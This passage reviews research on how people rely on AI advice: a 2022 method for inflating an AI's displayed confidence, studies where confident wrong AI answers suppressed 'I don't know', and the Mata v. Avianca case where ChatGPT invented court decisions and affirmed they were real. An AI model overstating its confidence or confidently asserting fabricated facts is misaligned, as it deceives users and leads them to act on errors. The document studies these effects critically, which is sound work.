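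Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had already argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that an AI can help people by overstating its confidence. Their participants chose between two options on questions about paintings, city photos, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%.

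People should therefore have relied heavily on the advice, but they changed their response, even slightly, only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues looked for a way to make up for this tendency to discount good advice.

They trained a model on several thousand of these responses to predict how people react to advice, then searched for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. If the AI's honest confidence in its recommendation is $c$, it displays $c'$, where

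$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\beta+\alpha\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This has the same form as the private correction that people learned in the experiment with coloured dots, but here the AI applies it before displaying its confidence, to raise the number. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the AI never displays a confidence below 73%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the exaggerated figures on 50 new people per task, some of whom saw the unexaggerated figures instead. Exaggeration improved people's accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it added 8.5 points to accuracy on the paintings and 1.7 on the city photos. The improvement across the American and British groups was too large to attribute to chance.

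#### Why it can work

Suppose a person is right with probability $u$ and the advice with probability $a$, their errors are independent, and there are two options. The advice would correct the person on a share $a(1-u)$ of the questions and mislead them on a share $(1-a)u$. If exaggeration makes people switch in a further share $s$ of these disagreements, their accuracy changes by

$$s\,\big[a(1-u)-(1-a)u\big]=s\,(a-u)$$

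If people are right 65% of the time on their own, the advice is right 85% of the time, and exaggerated confidence leads them to follow it on an extra 20% of questions, their accuracy rises by 4 points. Out of 100 questions, they correct about six more wrong answers and give up about two more right ones. When the advice is less accurate than the person, exaggeration lowers accuracy.

In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating the AI's confidence also helped less when its advice was less accurate. It added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, 1.9 at 79% and 0.7 at 75%.

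Exaggerated confidence makes people act on more errors, even when it raises their accuracy overall. In the example, it is worthwhile only if the harm from a newly adopted error is less than about three times the benefit of a newly corrected answer. That may be true for questions about paintings but hardly for questions about drug combinations.

#### Does later work bear it out?

In the 2024 city-photo experiment, by contrast, exaggerating the AI's confidence did harm, and the formula suggests part of the reason. The AI was only 5 points more accurate than its users, so exaggeration could not help them much. The harm was greater than the formula predicts because people with the calibrated AI were using it selectively. Their gain of 11.9 points implies an accuracy of about 77%, better than either the people or the AI alone. The exaggerated confidence figures seem to have made people less selective.

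Fregosi and colleagues present their results as a partial reply to the 2022 paper. As in that paper, their AI was far more accurate than its users. But its confidence labels were too high on some answers and too low on others, whereas the 2022 method raises the stated confidence of every answer and keeps the answers in the same order from least to most confident. So neither experiment repeats the conditions in which exaggeration helped.

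Those conditions look rarer with chatbots, whose users don't seem to discount advice much. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, people mostly went along with the model. When users already accept most advice, more confidence mainly removes the resistance that remains. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't study how people would adapt to an AI that always exaggerates its confidence.

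### The disappearing "I don't know"

The experiments described so far required participants to answer every question. Outside the laboratory, people can withhold judgment, as the man with the cold does when he decides to ask a pharmacist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people.

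All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI. The researchers chose details that are rarely described in writing and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, the model answered live, with instructions to be brief. In the others, people saw one of three wrong answers it had given earlier.

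When the AI was available, the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. Three larger experiments then added financial incentives for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
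| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and the effect was the same. The drop in right answers means that some people must have given up answers that they had right or would have reached on their own.

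#### Confidence and money

The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were right, so people roughly knew the limits of their knowledge. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were right, so the wrong advice had made people overconfident by about 66 points. These comparisons are approximate because the scale wasn't strictly a probability and people also rated their "I don't know" replies.

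Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and got more answers right. In the fourth and fifth experiments, they also declined to answer somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

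Under the payment rule in the fourth experiment, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Choosing to answer still made sense given what people with AI believed, because the payments break even at a 50% chance of being right, and the paid group with AI in the third experiment rated its confidence at about 74. Raising the stakes can make people more careful, but it can't help much if they are sure of a wrong answer.

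The AI did not express doubt in any of the conditions, so the experiments show only the effect of an unqualified answer. They did not test whether people would have replied "I don't know" more often if the AI had said it was "40% sure".

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They call it cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to delegating a task and checking the result. In their three main experiments, people could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, and always with a confident explanation.

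In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, against 65% for those without it, and confidence wasn't detectably lower among those who happened to get more wrong advice.

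In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but didn't reliably change how selective they were about the advice. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. That group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they got, compared with 20% in the control group.

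People got better at solving puzzles when given wrong advice, from 31% to 46%, but they improved more when working alone, from 42% to 64%. The gap between working alone and working with wrong advice therefore grew from about 12 points to about 19. Careful people have more to lose from bad advice, although the figures for working alone come from only one puzzle per person.

"Surrender" is a strong word for some of this behavior. People probably consulted the chatbot most on puzzles they couldn't solve, and someone without an answer has little basis for rejecting one. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their strongest evidence for a lack of scrutiny is the comparison of 93% with 80%, since these puzzles contain everything needed to check an answer and most people still accepted wrong ones.

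### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Participants may have had good reason to rely on the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that, and nobody told them that the questions had been chosen because models get them wrong. If the chatbots they had used before were usually right, it was reasonable to expect the same here. When the researchers tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, and the hardest question was the only one that all three got wrong.

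Studies that give people deliberately wrong advice provide a clean estimate of how likely a person is to act on an error they receive. These studies can't measure how often people receive errors, or whether having the chatbot leaves people better or worse off overall.

Whether access to a chatbot helps people overall depends on how often its advice is right. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, where the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, they would solve about 67%. On the same assumption, access would lower their accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than 60% of the time.

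Averages like these give every puzzle equal weight. For someone asking about a drug combination, the harm from following wrong advice a few times can outweigh many small gains, so the 80% matters more than the average. That figure might be higher or lower with a chatbot that is usually right. People would be less alert to its errors because they would be rarer, and the errors might also be harder to spot than the ones planted here. Marcoccia and colleagues list advice that is usually correct as an untested case.

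### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Most chatbots give reasons for their advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that reasons can either expose an error or make it more convincing, depending on the task.

An initial study gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence didn't change when they saw the answer alone, but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale when the explanation was added.

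The next study gave 100 people different kinds of help with similar puzzles from an AI that was right on six out of ten. People corrected 16% of the AI's errors when its answers came with a written explanation and 38% when it showed a probability for every option. With 20 people in each group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 61% across the kinds of help, and those differences could easily be chance.

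The results on verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test were quite different. There 80 people used answers from ChatGPT-5, again with six out of ten right:

| Help given | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
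| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's own explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and only the people who saw those explanations did better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, but they can check little in a verbal description of a visual pattern. This would also fit the earlier finding that explanations of trivia answers are a poor guide to their accuracy, because a reader who doesn't know the fact can't check the explanation either. An explanation of why two medicines are safe together is more like an explanation of a trivia answer, because it depends on facts the reader may not know.

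Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Displaying the probabilities didn't raise accuracy in either task, so good figures alone may not be enough. Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a program had used the probabilities instead. The program would have accepted the AI's answer when the top option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people read the probabilities themselves. They calculated this from existing data and didn't test it on new participants.

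### Errors acted on outside the laboratory

Court records provide some of the clearest cases of people acting on a chatbot's errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit about an injury on a flight, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It replied that it was, and that the others were real too and could be found in reputable legal databases. He told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make up cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

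This case has all four links between a wrong answer and harm. The model was wrong, it signalled no doubt, the lawyer who had questioned it noticed nothing, and a colleague signed and filed the brief. The first lawyer did something like asking for a confidence figure, but in the same conversation, where a model tends to rate its own answers too highly. Checking the databases the model named would have settled the question in minutes.

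Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings, but counting them can't show how well calibrated the chatbots were. The count includes only errors that lawyers acted on and somebody caught, and it leaves out every correct citation. Suppose courts had found 500 invented citations that a chatbot had presented as certain. If lawyers had taken 5,000 such citations from it, one in ten was false and the chatbot was badly overconfident, but if they had taken five million, only one in 10,000 was false and its certainty was nearly justified.

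The records also rarely include what the chatbot wrote about its own confidence, so we usually can't tell a lawyer who ignored a clear warning from one who never got any. Naboulsi's test of invented citations does give a rate, but it is the rate at which models produce such errors, not the rate at which lawyers file them.
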